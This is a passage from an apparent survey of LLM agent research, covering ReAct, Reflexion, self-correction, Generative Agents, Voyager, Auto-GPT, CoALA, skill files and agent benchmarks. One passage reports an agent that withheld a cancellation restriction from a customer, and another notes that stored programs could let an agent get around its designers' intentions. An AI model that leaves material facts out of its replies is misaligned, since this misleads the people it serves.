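Because the two methods failed for different reasons, Yao and colleagues combined them. In one version, the model switched to chain of thought if ReAct had no answer after seven steps on HotpotQA or five on FEVER. In the other, it wrote *n* separate chains of thought and switched to ReAct if fewer than *n*/2 of them agreed on the most common answer. The researchers treated disagreement as a sign that the model did not know the facts. The combinations did best on both tests, and needed only three to five chains of thought to match the accuracy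 of a majority vote over 21 chains without ReAct.

These scores were still far below those of systems trained for each test, which reached 67.5 on HotpotQA and 89.5 on FEVER. According to Yao and colleagues, those systems were trained on about 140,000 and 90,000 examples, respectively.

### Rearranged and empty thoughts

Yao and colleagues also edited an agent's thoughts by hand during a household task in a game. The agent had failed to fetch a keychain after writing a false statement about the game. When they deleted that statement and added a hint to a later thought, the agent completed the task. This suggests that the content of a thought can affect whether the agent succeeds, but it is a single case.

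Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), whose group had also created PlanBench, studied the question more systematically in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*. They kept the original ALFWorld set-up and changed only the solved examples in the prompt. The two GPT-3.5 models played all 134 games, while GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus played 60 each because of the cost.

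| Examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ReAct | 27.6% | 44.7% | 23.3% | 56.6% |
| All thoughts placed first | 46.6% | 61.9% | 43.3% | 50.0% |
| Placebo thoughts | 30.0% | 41.0% | 36.6% | 30.0% |
| Failed actions instead of advice | 43.3% | 47.0% | 50.0% | 53.3% |
| One example from another task type | 28.3% | 17.9% | 16.6% | 60.0% |
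| Both examples from another task type | 1.6% | 5.2% | 0% | 6.6% |

Placing all the thoughts before the first action raised the three GPT models' scores by 17 to 20 points. Verma and colleagues concluded that ReAct's success does not come from interleaving. This is a fair conclusion for those models in ALFWorld, where each of the six task types follows predictable steps and the agent can write a full plan at the start. The agent still acted one step at a time and read each observation. Verma and colleagues did not test questions like the one about the Colorado orogeny, where the first search determines what to look for next.

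The placebo thoughts were stock phrases with no information about the task. With them, the GPT-3.5 scores hardly changed and GPT-4's rose, which Verma and colleagues took as evidence that the content of the thoughts matters little. But Claude 3 Opus's score fell from 56.6% to 30%, which suggests that the content does matter. Each score comes from 60 games, so the standard error of a difference is 8 or 9 points. GPT-4's rise of 13 points could therefore be chance, but Claude's fall of 27 points is less likely to be.

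Claude 3 Opus was also the strongest of the four models with the original prompt. One possible explanation is that it used its thoughts while the weaker models mostly did not. Verma and colleagues report that the action following a thought was invalid 40% of the time for GPT-3.5 Instruct and 80% of the time for GPT-3.5 Turbo. But one model in one environment is too little evidence to confirm this explanation.

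Another reason to treat GPT-4's results with caution is that it scored only 23.3% with the original prompt, while the older GPT-3 had reached 78.4% in the ReAct paper. GPT-4 is a chat model, and the prompt is written as a long text to continue, which may have put it at a disadvantage. Many changes to the prompt might have improved such a low score. GPT-4's best result with altered thoughts, 50%, came from examples that showed two failed actions and gave no advice about the next step.

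The strongest part of the criticism concerns the choice of examples. When both examples came from another type of task, no model succeeded more than 6.6% of the time. Some of this drop may have occurred because the examples left out commands the model needed. The original prompt does not list the game's commands, so the model has to learn them from the examples. For heating tasks, Verma and colleagues used examples that only involved moving an object, which never show the command for heating.

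Two further tests with GPT-3.5 Instruct avoid this problem because their examples contained every command the model needed. When the examples showed how to put down one object but the task was to put down two, success fell from 52% to 9%. When the examples showed how to heat an object and then put it somewhere but the task was only to put it somewhere, success fell from 18% to 0%. These results support the view that the model was largely copying its examples.

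Changes in wording also lowered some models' success rates. Replacing names in the examples with synonyms, such as "cupboard" for "cabinet", cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 27.6% to 1.6%. The other three models changed by 10 points or less, and GPT-3.5 Instruct improved slightly.

### From examples to training

If a model needs examples that closely match its task, somebody has to write new ones for every kind of task. In the ReAct paper, Yao and colleagues had already tried training models instead. ReAct was the worst of four prompting methods for the 8- and 62-billion-parameter PaLM models, because these smaller models could not learn to reason and act from a handful of examples. The researchers therefore collected 3,000 HotpotQA runs in which ReAct had led to the right answer, and trained the smaller models to reproduce them, including the thoughts.

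After this training, ReAct was the best of the four methods. The 8-billion-parameter model trained with ReAct beat every prompting method on the 62-billion-parameter model, and the 62-billion-parameter model, trained the same way, beat every prompting method on the full-sized PaLM. Training on plain answers or chains of thought worked much less well. Yao and colleagues explain that such training mostly teaches a model to memorise facts, whereas training on ReAct runs teaches it how to find them.

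Current models no longer need the hand-written format. Their developers train them to reason and call tools, and they can do both in the same run without solved examples. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude models can reason after each tool result before deciding what to do next, with no extra configuration. They can also skip reasoning on some turns.

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes this pattern, now usually called interleaved thinking, for a family of models from the Chinese company MiniMax:

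τ = (*r*₁, *a*₁, *o*₁, *r*₂, *a*₂, *o*₂, …, *r*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *o*ₜ)

Here τ is the trajectory, and each *r* is a passage of reasoning, followed by an action *a* and an observation *o*. The model reads all the earlier reasoning before it writes more. This happened automatically in ReAct because thoughts were ordinary text in the prompt. Newer software often handles reasoning separately from the rest of the output, and an application can lose that reasoning between steps. The model's input then includes its earlier actions and their results, but the model has to infer the purpose of those actions again.

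MiniMax (2025) measured the effect of keeping or discarding earlier reasoning with its M2 model:

| Benchmark | Type of task | Kept | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 69.4 | 67.2 |
| Tau² | Customer service | 87 | 64 |
| BrowseComp | Difficult web searches | 44.0 | 31.4 |
| GAIA | Questions that require tools | 75.7 | 67.9 |
| xBench | Search and research | 72.0 | 66.0 |

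Other developers also report gains when a model keeps its earlier reasoning. *DeepTool* (2026), which trains a model to think between tool calls, reports better results on all seven of its benchmarks when the model keeps its reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* reports that passing earlier reasoning back to the model through a newer interface raised its score on the retail tasks of Tau-Bench, a customer-service benchmark, from 73.9% to 78.2%. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* warns that a model that loses its reasoning may give worse answers and use tokens repeating work.

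M2's developers designed it to work with its earlier reasoning in view, so part of the loss may come from removing text the model was designed to use. These comparisons therefore do not measure what a model would do if it had never reasoned between actions.

### Turning the reasoning on and off

A more direct test compares the same agent with and without a way to write down its reasoning. In March 2025 Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a "think" tool, which only stores the text the model writes. This is close to ReAct's original idea that a thought is an action that leaves the environment unchanged. On Tau-Bench's airline tasks, success rose from 37.0% to 57.0%, but only with a prompt that also gave examples of how to reason about customers' requests. On the retail tasks, the tool alone raised success from 78.3% to 81.2%.

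*Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) reports a similar test on visual puzzles. Removing a think tool lowered the share solved within two attempts from 57.5% to 51.75% and cut the cost by 32%. The reduced system still did far better than a single chain-of-thought call, which solved 30%. Most of its advantage came from dividing the work between specialised agents and checking solutions by running code.

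Li, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Is Not Telling*, found that forcing models to use a think tool before every step often lowered their success. They tested five models on Tau-Bench's shop and airline tasks and on a set of phone tasks, and average success fell in 10 of the 15 comparisons. For example, GPT-5 dropped from 74.8% to 69.6% on the shop tasks, though GPT-4.1 rose from 44% to 52% on the airline tasks. The contrast with Anthropic's results may be partly due to forcing a thought at every step instead of letting the model decide when it needs one.

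Li and colleagues trace many of the failures to information the agent never passed on to the customer. In one case, a customer wanted to cancel a garden hose that was part of a larger order. Without the think tool, the agent said it could only cancel the entire order, and the customer decided to keep the order. With the tool, the agent wrote private notes about the request but left this restriction out of its reply, so the customer confirmed the cancellation. A prompt telling agents to disclose such information reduced the harm from forced thinking.

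Reasoning can also keep an agent from acting when it should. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes runs in which a model made an error doing a calculation in its reasoning, although it would have used a code tool correctly without the thinking step. In other runs, it searched for confirmation of a mistaken belief, or decided that it couldn't access an online document before trying to open it.

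The effect also differs between the parts of a task. *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus in simulated physical environments. Thinking improved perception and planning but lowered success on precise actions such as aligning objects and navigating. In *ToolSearcher* (2026), turning on built-in thinking in three general-purpose models did not make them better overall at choosing tools from a large collection. The paper suggests that extra reasoning can lead a model that has not been trained on that task to search for functions it does not need.

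## Memory, self-correction and self-directed agents

A ReAct agent can use an earlier thought or observation only while it is still in the context, and a long run can produce more text than the model can read at once. Costs also rise before the context is full. If each step adds 1,000 tokens and the scaffold resends everything, the model reads about 1.3 million tokens over 50 steps. Scaffolds therefore drop or summarise older history, but the agent may then repeat work.

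Nothing carries over between runs. An agent that has searched ten cabinets and failed starts its next attempt with the same prompt and the same model parameters. Retraining the model after every failure would be slow and expensive. In 2023 several groups instead saved text or programs outside the model and later put some of them back into the context. The groups differed in what they saved and how they chose what to put back.

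### Reflexion: lessons from failed attempts

Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, had an agent write a lesson about each failure before trying the same task again. Shunyu Yao, who had led the work on ReAct, was one of them. The procedure has four steps:

1. The agent attempts the task.
2. An evaluator decides whether the attempt failed. Depending on the task, the evaluator is a simple rule, a set of tests or another call to a language model.
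3. After a failure, a language model reads the trajectory and writes a short lesson.
4. The scaffold resets the environment, adds the lesson to the prompt and starts again.

The prompt holds only the latest one to three lessons, so that it does not outgrow the context.

In one ALFWorld game, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. After searching the drawers, it found a desk with both a mug and a lamp, but it took the mug to a different desk and tried to switch on a lamp that was not there. Its lesson from this failure included the lamp's location and the advice to look for the lamp before the mug. On the second attempt, the agent went straight to the right desk, took the mug and switched on the lamp. It still took the mug first, so the useful part of the lesson was probably the lamp's location, which helps only in the same room.

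Shinn and colleagues treated an ALFWorld attempt as failing if the agent kept repeating an action and getting the same response, or if it took more than 30 actions. The agent then wrote a lesson. Over 12 rounds of attempts, it completed 130 of the 134 games, about 22 percentage points more than an agent that retried without lessons. A game counted as completed if any attempt succeeded, so this total is not comparable with ReAct's 71%, which came from single attempts.

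On 100 HotpotQA questions, lessons raised the score of a GPT-4 agent with access to Wikipedia from 39% to 51%. The evaluator compared each answer with the correct one, which isn't available when someone asks a real question.

The programming experiments were more realistic. The model wrote up to six tests for its own program, ran them and used the failures to write a lesson. On HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems, GPT-4 solved 80.1% of the Python problems in one attempt and 91.0% with Reflexion. On MBPP, a similar benchmark, Reflexion lowered its score from 80.1% to 77.1%. Shinn and colleagues traced the difference to the quality of the model's tests. When a wrong program passes its tests, the agent submits it and writes no lesson. On MBPP, 16.3% of the programs that passed were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval.

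Reflexion did not help with every task or every model. On 100 WebShop requests, the agent showed no sign of improvement after four attempts, and the lessons it wrote for itself were not useful. StarChat-beta, a weaker open model, scored 26% on HumanEval with or without the method.

### Self-correction without feedback

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether models can find their own mistakes without outside feedback. They had a model answer a question, review its answer and answer again. In one version, software checked each answer against the correct one and stopped the revisions once the model was right. In the other, the model decided for itself whether to keep its answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

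| Model and test | First answer | Software stops at the right answer | Two reviews without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K (mathematics) | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA (multiple choice) | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

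If software stops the model from revising once its answer is right, the model can never replace a correct answer with a wrong one. On a multiple-choice test, trying another option will also succeed some of the time. Without software to stop it, GPT-3.5 changed right answers on GSM8K to wrong ones more often than the reverse. Its accuracy also fell sharply on CommonSenseQA, possibly in part because of the prompt, since asking a model to look for problems can push it towards another plausible option. But GPT-4 Turbo did not improve with any of three review prompts.

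Huang and colleagues also found unfair comparisons in earlier work. In one method, several copies of a model debate an answer. With nine responses per question, debate scored 83.0% on GSM8K, while a majority vote over nine independent responses scored 88.2%. Another method had appeared to raise the score on a writing test from 44 to 67, but its feedback prompt contained instructions missing from the original prompt. When Huang and colleagues added those instructions to the original prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8 and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

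They listed Reflexion among the methods that rely on correct answers. This is a fair criticism of its HotpotQA result, but the programming agent got its feedback from running code, and the household agent got its feedback from the game. Shinn and colleagues had also tested what happens without such feedback, using 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust:

| GPT-4 agent | Solved |
|---|---|
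| One attempt | 60% |
| Lessons without tests | 52% |
| Tests without lessons | 60% |
| Tests and lessons | 68% |

Each eight-point difference is only four problems, so these figures are rough. But they agree with Huang and colleagues' results, because reviewing a program without tests made it worse. They also suggest that the lesson gives some further help once a test has exposed an error. Reflexion therefore shows that a model can make good use of outside feedback, even if it judges its own reasoning poorly.

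Later work has found that self-correction without feedback can help when an answer is easy to check. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*. The models improved most clearly on SAT problems, which require choosing true or false for each variable so that a logical formula holds. Finding a solution can be very hard, but checking one only requires substituting the values. A second attempt raised Mistral Large's score from 35% to 65% and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 76% to 94%. At most 2.1% of the SAT answers changed from right to wrong, compared with up to 13.25% on two sets of general reasoning and expert-knowledge questions.

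The gains on those other sets were smaller, and two models scored slightly lower on multiple-choice reasoning questions. Stav and colleagues compared a process of two or three model calls with a single call and did not test a majority vote, so their results do not show whether reviewing an answer is better than using the same computation for fresh attempts.

Better models may also make mistakes that are harder to correct. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its errors on math problems, while a stronger DeepSeek model corrected 16.7%. However, the difference could easily be due to chance, because the DeepSeek model answered 94% of 500 problems correctly and so had only about 30 errors to correct, of which it corrected about five.

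### Generative Agents: choosing what to recall

Reflexion can put its few lessons straight into the prompt, but an agent that runs for days needs a way to select from a much longer record. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated town where 25 characters, whose behaviour is generated by ChatGPT, plan their days, talk to each other and form relationships. Each character has a memory stream, a timestamped list of everything it has observed, written in plain sentences.

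Before a character acts or speaks, software scores every memory in the stream:

score = α₁ × recency + α₂ × importance + α₃ × relevance

- **Recency** is 0.995 to the power of *h*, where *h* is the number of game hours since the software last retrieved the memory.
- **Importance** is a number from 1 to 10 that the language model assigns when the memory is created. Cleaning a room scored 2, and asking someone out on a date scored 8.
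- **Relevance** is the cosine similarity between the vector for the memory and the vector for the current situation.

The software rescales each of the three quantities so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1. All three weights α are 1. The software then adds memories to the prompt, starting with the highest-scoring, until the available space is full.

Suppose Isabella, who runs the café, is deciding whom to ask for help with decorations for a Valentine's Day party. With three memories and invented numbers, the scores might be:

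| Memory | Hours since retrieval | Importance | Similarity | Rescaled sum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isabella and Maria discussed plans for the party | 21 | 6 | 0.75 | 0 + 1 + 1 | 2.00 |
| Maria is studying for a chemistry test at the café | 11 | 3 | 0.45 | 0.49 + 0.40 + 0.50 | 1.39 |
| The refrigerator is empty | 1 | 1 | 0.15 | 1 + 0 + 0 | 1.00 |

If the prompt has room for two memories, the two about Maria go in. Without rescaling, recency would have little effect here, because its values range only from 0.90 to 0.995. Recency is measured from a memory's last retrieval, so retrieving a memory makes it easier to retrieve again soon afterwards.

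An agent that draws only on single observations does not always decide well. When Park and colleagues asked a character called Klaus whom he would like to spend an hour with, he named Wolfgang, the neighbour he passed most often but barely knew. They therefore had the model write broader conclusions, called reflections, two or three times a day. The model reads the 100 latest memories, writes three questions about them, retrieves memories relevant to each question and adds the conclusions it infers to the same memory stream. When Klaus also had reflections, including one about his dedication to research, he chose Maria, who shared that interest.

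The memory stream also stores plans. Without a plan, the model could have Klaus eat lunch at noon, at half past twelve and again at one, because lunch is plausible at each of those times.

To test the design, Park and colleagues interviewed the characters and had 100 people rank the answers by how believable they were. They converted the rankings to a rating similar to those used in chess:

| Source of the answers | Rating |
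|---|---|
| Full design | 29.89 |
| Without reflections | 26.88 |
| Without reflections or plans | 25.64 |
| Crowdworkers playing the character | 22.95 |
| Without any memory stream | 21.21 |

The ratings measure whether an answer suits the character, so they do not show that this memory would help an agent complete a task. The crowdworkers were not expert writers, and Park and colleagues did not intend them to represent the best human performance.

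A two-day simulation tested more directly whether information lasted. At the start, only Isabella had a memory of planning the party. By the end, 13 of the 25 characters knew about it, and five of the 12 she had invited came. Four of the seven who stayed away said they were interested but had made no plan to go. Retrieval also failed in odd ways. A character called Tom recalled that he intended to discuss the local election at the party, but was not sure there was one. The simulation took several days to run and cost thousands of dollars.

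Most memory systems based on retrieval still use this scoring rule, according to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026).

### Voyager: a library of programs

An agent can also store a procedure that it has already tested. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, used GPT-4 to play Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make increasingly advanced tools. Their agent does not see the screen or press keys. It writes JavaScript programs that control the character, and receives descriptions of its surroundings and possessions as text. It works in a cycle:

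1. GPT-4 proposes a task that suits the character's situation and earlier successes.
2. Software retrieves the five most relevant programs from the library and adds them to the prompt.
3. GPT-4 writes a new program, which may call the stored ones. A program for fighting a zombie, for example, can call one that makes a stone sword.
4. The game runs the program and returns messages, such as how many more iron ingots the character needs, and any programming errors.
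5. A separate call to GPT-4 judges from the character's new state whether the task is complete. If it is not, GPT-4 revises the program, for up to four rounds.
6. The library stores each successful program with a description, which the software later uses to find it.

Voyager found 63 different items within 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the other agents that Wang and colleagues tried. They then emptied the character's inventory, moved the character to a new world and gave Voyager four tasks it had not attempted before. The table gives the average number of rounds needed, with the number of successful runs out of three in brackets.

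| Agent | Diamond pickaxe | Golden sword | Lava bucket | Compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | 19 (3) | 18 (3) | 21 (3) | 18 (3) |
| Voyager without its library | 36 (2) | 30 (3) | 27 (3) | 26 (3) |
| Auto-GPT with Voyager's library | 39 (1) | 30 (1) | failed | 30 (2) |
| Auto-GPT | failed | failed | failed | failed |

The library mainly saved time. Without it, Voyager still succeeded in 11 of 12 runs but needed more rounds. The library had little effect on making basic tools, though in the main experiment only Voyager with the library made a diamond tool, in one of three runs. Auto-GPT also did better with the library, so the stored programs were useful to a different agent. But Wang and colleagues had to adapt Auto-GPT to Minecraft themselves, and three runs per task is a small sample.

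Other parts of the design mattered more in the exploration test. Replacing the proposed tasks with random ones cut the number of items found by 93%, and removing the check for success cut it by 73%. The check's importance is consistent with Huang and colleagues' results because the judge, though also GPT-4, had outside evidence of what the character possessed after the program had run. It still made mistakes, such as not recognising that spider string in the inventory meant the character had beaten a spider.

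*Odyssey* (2024), a later Minecraft agent, also relies on a library of programs. Using this library, it obtained a diamond within ten minutes in 92.5% of runs.

### Auto-GPT and BabyAGI: agents that write their own task lists

Voyager chose its own tasks, but only within one game. In spring 2023 two programs applied a similar idea to almost any goal a user typed in. Toran Bruce Richards, founder of the software company Significant Gravitas, released one of them, Auto-GPT, on 30 March, according to IBM's *What is AutoGPT?* It uses GPT-4 to split a goal into tasks and work through them in a loop. The project's description, Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT*, calls the program experimental but says it can "autonomously achieve whatever goal you set".

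Yohei Nakajima, a venture capital investor, created BabyAGI at about the same time. He had seen people use ChatGPT as a business co-founder and wanted to automate an entire company, as he told Fortune (2023). A friend suggested the name, after which Nakajima realised that the program worked better as a general system for carrying out tasks. His write-up, *Task-driven Autonomous Agent Utilizing GPT-4, Pinecone, and LangChain for Diverse Applications*, describes three repeated steps:

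1. GPT-4 carries out the first task on the list, and the program stores the result.
2. GPT-4 uses the result to write new tasks that do not overlap with those already on the list.
3. GPT-4 puts the list in order of priority.

*What is BabyAGI?*, by Belcic and Stryker, explains that BabyAGI stores each result with a vector and retrieves related results as context for later tasks. This resembles the relevance part of the score that Generative Agents uses to retrieve memories. BabyAGI has no step that checks whether a result is right, so an early error can become the basis for more tasks.

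Auto-GPT became the top trending project on GitHub, and people gave it real responsibilities. New Atlas' *The insane promise* quotes the chief executive of DoNotPay, a consumer services company, as saying he had given it access to his bank, credit report and email and was $217.85 better off so far. The article also notes that the story was good marketing for DoNotPay. Another user had Auto-GPT sign cryptocurrency transactions.

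Such stories did not show how often the programs succeeded, and neither did Nakajima's write-up, which only describes a procedure. The best controlled evidence on Auto-GPT from that spring comes from Wang and colleagues, who tested a version of it in Minecraft. It made wooden, stone and iron tools in all three runs, but took 92 rounds to make its first wooden tool, while Voyager took six. The lack of better evidence added to the demand for agent benchmarks.

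Users soon reported that Auto-GPT often got stuck in loops. Chatterjee wrote in *You Shouldn’t Get on the AutoGPT Hype Train Yet. Here's Why* that the program could run for long periods without producing a result, and that many developers considered it unsuitable for production use. Developers attributed the loops to poor memory, since the program could retry a subtask with no record of its earlier attempt. It also lost sight of its goal, which Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, blamed on the model's limited context.

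These failures were also expensive, because every repeated step required another paid call to GPT-4. Jina AI, a search software company, listed high costs among the main barriers to practical use. It also criticised Auto-GPT for not separating development from production. A program that has worked out how to do a task should be able to save the method and reuse it cheaply, as Voyager did with its library. Jina AI also thought a vector database was more than Auto-GPT needed for its memory.

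### CoALA: a common description

By late 2023 many agents had some form of memory, and their developers described them in different terms. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) proposed a common framework, CoALA, based on older AI research into how programs can combine memory with decision-making. CoALA describes an agent by its memory, its action space and its decision procedure.

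Working memory holds what the agent needs for the current decision. CoALA divides long-term memory into three kinds: episodic memory records past events, semantic memory holds facts and conclusions, and procedural memory contains ways of doing things. Every agent has some procedural memory in its code and its model's parameters, but only some agents can add to it.

The action space includes external actions, such as moving a character, and three kinds of internal action. Retrieval reads from long-term memory, reasoning changes working memory, and learning writes to long-term memory. The decision procedure proposes actions, may evaluate them, and selects one to carry out.

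| Agent | Long-term memory it can write to | Internal actions | Decision procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | None | Reasoning | Proposes one action |
| Generative Agents | Episodic and semantic | Reasoning, retrieval, learning | Proposes one action |
| Voyager | Procedural | Reasoning, retrieval, learning | Proposes one action |

Generative Agents stores both episodic memories, such as an observation that Maria is studying, and semantic ones, such as the conclusion that she is dedicated to research. Voyager's programs are procedural memory because the agent can run them. The boundaries between these types are not always clear. Shinn and colleagues call Reflexion's lessons episodic memory, while *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* treats them as semantic because they are conclusions drawn from an event.

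The framework shows what researchers had neglected, though it does not predict which design will work best. Few agents compared several possible actions before choosing one, and researchers had done little work on changing or deleting memories. The paper found no agent that could learn a new way of making decisions. It also warned that adding to procedural memory is riskier than saving facts or events, because a new program can introduce bugs or let an agent get around its designers' intentions.

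### Stored skills in 2026

Many coding agents now keep notes in text files, such as `CLAUDE.md`, that later sessions can read. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* describes these files as one form of a wider principle that an agent manages its own memory. Agents also use skill files, which contain instructions for a type of work, such as editing spreadsheets or querying a database. Unlike Voyager's programs, skill files consist largely of written guidance, so the model still has to apply it to each task.

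In *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents*, Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues (2026) tested how much such files help. Their benchmark, AFTER, covers 382 workplace tasks, 22 skills and six professional roles, including data scientist and project manager. Automated tests check the agents' work. The benchmark specifies which skills belong to each task, so a bad result cannot come from retrieving the wrong file.

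Skill files raised task completion rates by an average of 2.8 percentage points. GPT-5.4's rate, for example, rose from 47.6% to 50.1%. These figures use the better result from two files, one handwritten and one written by a language model, which makes the gains look somewhat larger. When another model revised the handwritten files once, using records of earlier attempts, results improved by a further 3.7 to 6.7 points.

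Experience from one kind of work did not always help with another. Belikova and colleagues revised a skill for handling PDF files in two ways, once using project managers' tasks and once using data scientists' tasks. Each version improved results in its own role, by 11.7 points for project managers and 6.2 for data scientists, but lowered results in the other role by 4.8 to 7.5 points. Project managers' tasks tended to involve summarising documents, while data scientists needed to extract data from them.

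More varied experience produced more general skills. Files based on several models' attempts led to 73.1% accuracy in a test across models, compared with 36.0% to 59.4% for those based on a single model's attempts. Gains on the tasks used for revision did not always extend to new tasks. One system gained 14.9 points on the revision tasks but lost 2.7 on new ones.

### Tests of improvement from experience

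AFTER measures stored instructions for office work. *S³Gym* tests whether agents can improve by practising without being told their scores. It uses seven text-based games, including Minesweeper, Snake and a simplified *Plants vs. Zombies*. An agent plays 30 practice games under easier rules and estimates the reward for each of its moves. After every three practice games, it plays three games that do not count as practice, under stricter rules.

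The benchmark compares an agent that reads its raw history with one that reads its own summary. Summaries had mixed effects in the benchmark's games, although *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* argues that compressing memories often matters more than accumulating them. In a puzzle with chess pieces, summaries raised GPT-5.5's average score from 0.02 to 0.53 and lowered Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 0.55 to 0.21. In *Plants vs. Zombies*, they lowered GPT-5.5's score from 44.0 to 33.5. A summary can preserve a useful strategy, but it can also leave out an exact detail or preserve a mistake.

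The paper explains these differences mainly by the type of game. The chess results suggest the model matters as well, since two models' scores moved in opposite directions on the same puzzle. Each evaluation uses only three games, so the scores also vary by chance. One of the benchmark's measures of improvement counts rises above the starting score but ignores falls below it. Random variation alone can therefore look like progress on that measure, which makes the average scores a safer guide.

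The agents' estimates of their own rewards were only partly reliable. In five games, the estimates matched the actual score 82% to 88% of the time on whether a move had earned anything, but this overstates their accuracy because most moves earned nothing. Agreement was about 50% in the chess puzzle and 67% in a game about trusting an opponent. The accuracy of the estimates also had almost no correlation with improvement (−0.01), so the agents had trouble using what they had learned even when they judged it correctly.

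Training the model on its own practice games was no more dependable. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, went from 0 to a best score of 30 in the trust game but did not improve in three other games. In *Plants vs. Zombies*, its score fell from 23 to 6 after the first round of training and never recovered.

Studies of agents doing long series of tasks have found similar problems. *S³Gym* cites research in which the benefit of memory depended heavily on task order, and other research in which improvements did not build on one another. In another case, a single defective skill in a shared collection harmed the agent's later work, the kind of risk that CoALA's designers had linked to procedural memory. Such effects are difficult to measure, so PAST-Bench, a recent benchmark for personal assistants, runs the same series of tasks with and without the agent's saved experience.

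## The case for testing language models as agents

By mid-2023, developers had built agents that shopped, played Minecraft and wrote their own task lists, but most published scores for language models still came from tests with fixed questions. Researchers have since given five main arguments for running a model in a loop and scoring what it achieves. Some are stronger than others, and tests with fixed questions still have some advantages.

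### What static benchmarks measured

In a static benchmark, the model answers each question once and nothing happens as a result. MMLU, one of the most widely used from 2021 onwards, has four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from school mathematics to law. BIG-bench (2022) gathered more than 200 tasks from hundreds of researchers, nearly all of which also needed only one reply per question. HELM (2022), from Stanford University, tested 30 models under the same conditions and reported seven qualities, including accuracy, bias and how well a model's confidence matched its accuracy.

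These tests suited the way people used language models at the time. Guo, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models*, explain that earlier benchmarks usually covered a single task and often supplied data for training on it. Once models could attempt new tasks from a prompt, researchers dropped the training data and began testing broad abilities such as knowledge and reasoning. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026) says static benchmarks remain valuable because they are standardised and repeatable and make models easy to compare.

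### Answering and acting

An MMLU question gives the model all the information it will get, and the model only has to pick a letter. An agent at a terminal has to find the information it needs, write each action in a form the scaffold can read, and change course when a result is unexpected. If answering questions and acting are partly separate skills, a model can do well at the first and badly at the second. In an early example, people often judged GPT-3's household plans correct, but the simulator could rarely run them. In AgentBench, Liu and colleagues also found that open models with competitive scores on static tests did much worse than commercial ones.

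*APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) compared scores on static benchmarks with results on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix bugs in real software. Six models scored between 86 and 88 on MMLU, but their agent scores differed by 30 percentage points. Scores on tests of mathematics and short programs also correlated only weakly with the agent scores.

This comparison probably understates the connection between static and agent scores. The six models are within two points of each other on MMLU, so there is almost no variation to correlate with anything else. The static scores also came from base models, which had only learned to predict text, while the agent scores came from versions with further training, which may have caused much of the difference. Even so, someone choosing between these six models for agent work would learn almost nothing from their MMLU scores.

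Qin and colleagues turned records of successful agent runs into almost 6,000 fixed questions. A typical question shows the first few steps of a run and asks the model to choose the next plan or write the next command. They report that these questions predict a model's later performance as an agent better than general benchmarks do. MMLU's content is therefore part of the problem, as well as its format. But each question starts from successful steps that the model did not take itself, so the model never has to deal with its own earlier mistakes.

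### How errors add up

Suppose a task takes *n* steps, an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and any mistake ruins the whole task. The chance of success is then

*P* = *pⁿ*

If a task takes 50 steps and every step must be right, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes the task in 61% of its attempts, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time completes it in 8%. On a static test of 100 steps, their scores would differ by four points.

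Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the task length *H* at which an agent's success rate falls to *s*:

*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

If errors are independent and a single one fails the task, an agent has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 14 steps at 95% accuracy per step, 69 steps at 99% and 693 steps at 99.9%. A gain of less than one point near the top of a static test can therefore mean that an agent can do tasks ten times as long.

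Both assumptions are simplifications. The first is that accuracy stays constant and one step does not affect the next. Sinha and colleagues tested it with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt pairs common words with numbers, and on every turn the model receives one word and adds its number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but within 15 turns even the best model in this experiment, with 32 billion parameters, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

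The models' accuracy also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues put wrong totals into the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the more new errors the models made at turn 100, even with over 200 billion parameters. This is probably because a text predictor continues the pattern in its context, including a pattern of mistakes. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not show the effect.

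In agent work, an early mistake can also persist in a file or a plan. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes runs in which a missing filter or a wrong identifier causes errors in a table that the agent treats as correct in later steps. The final output can match the table and still be wrong.

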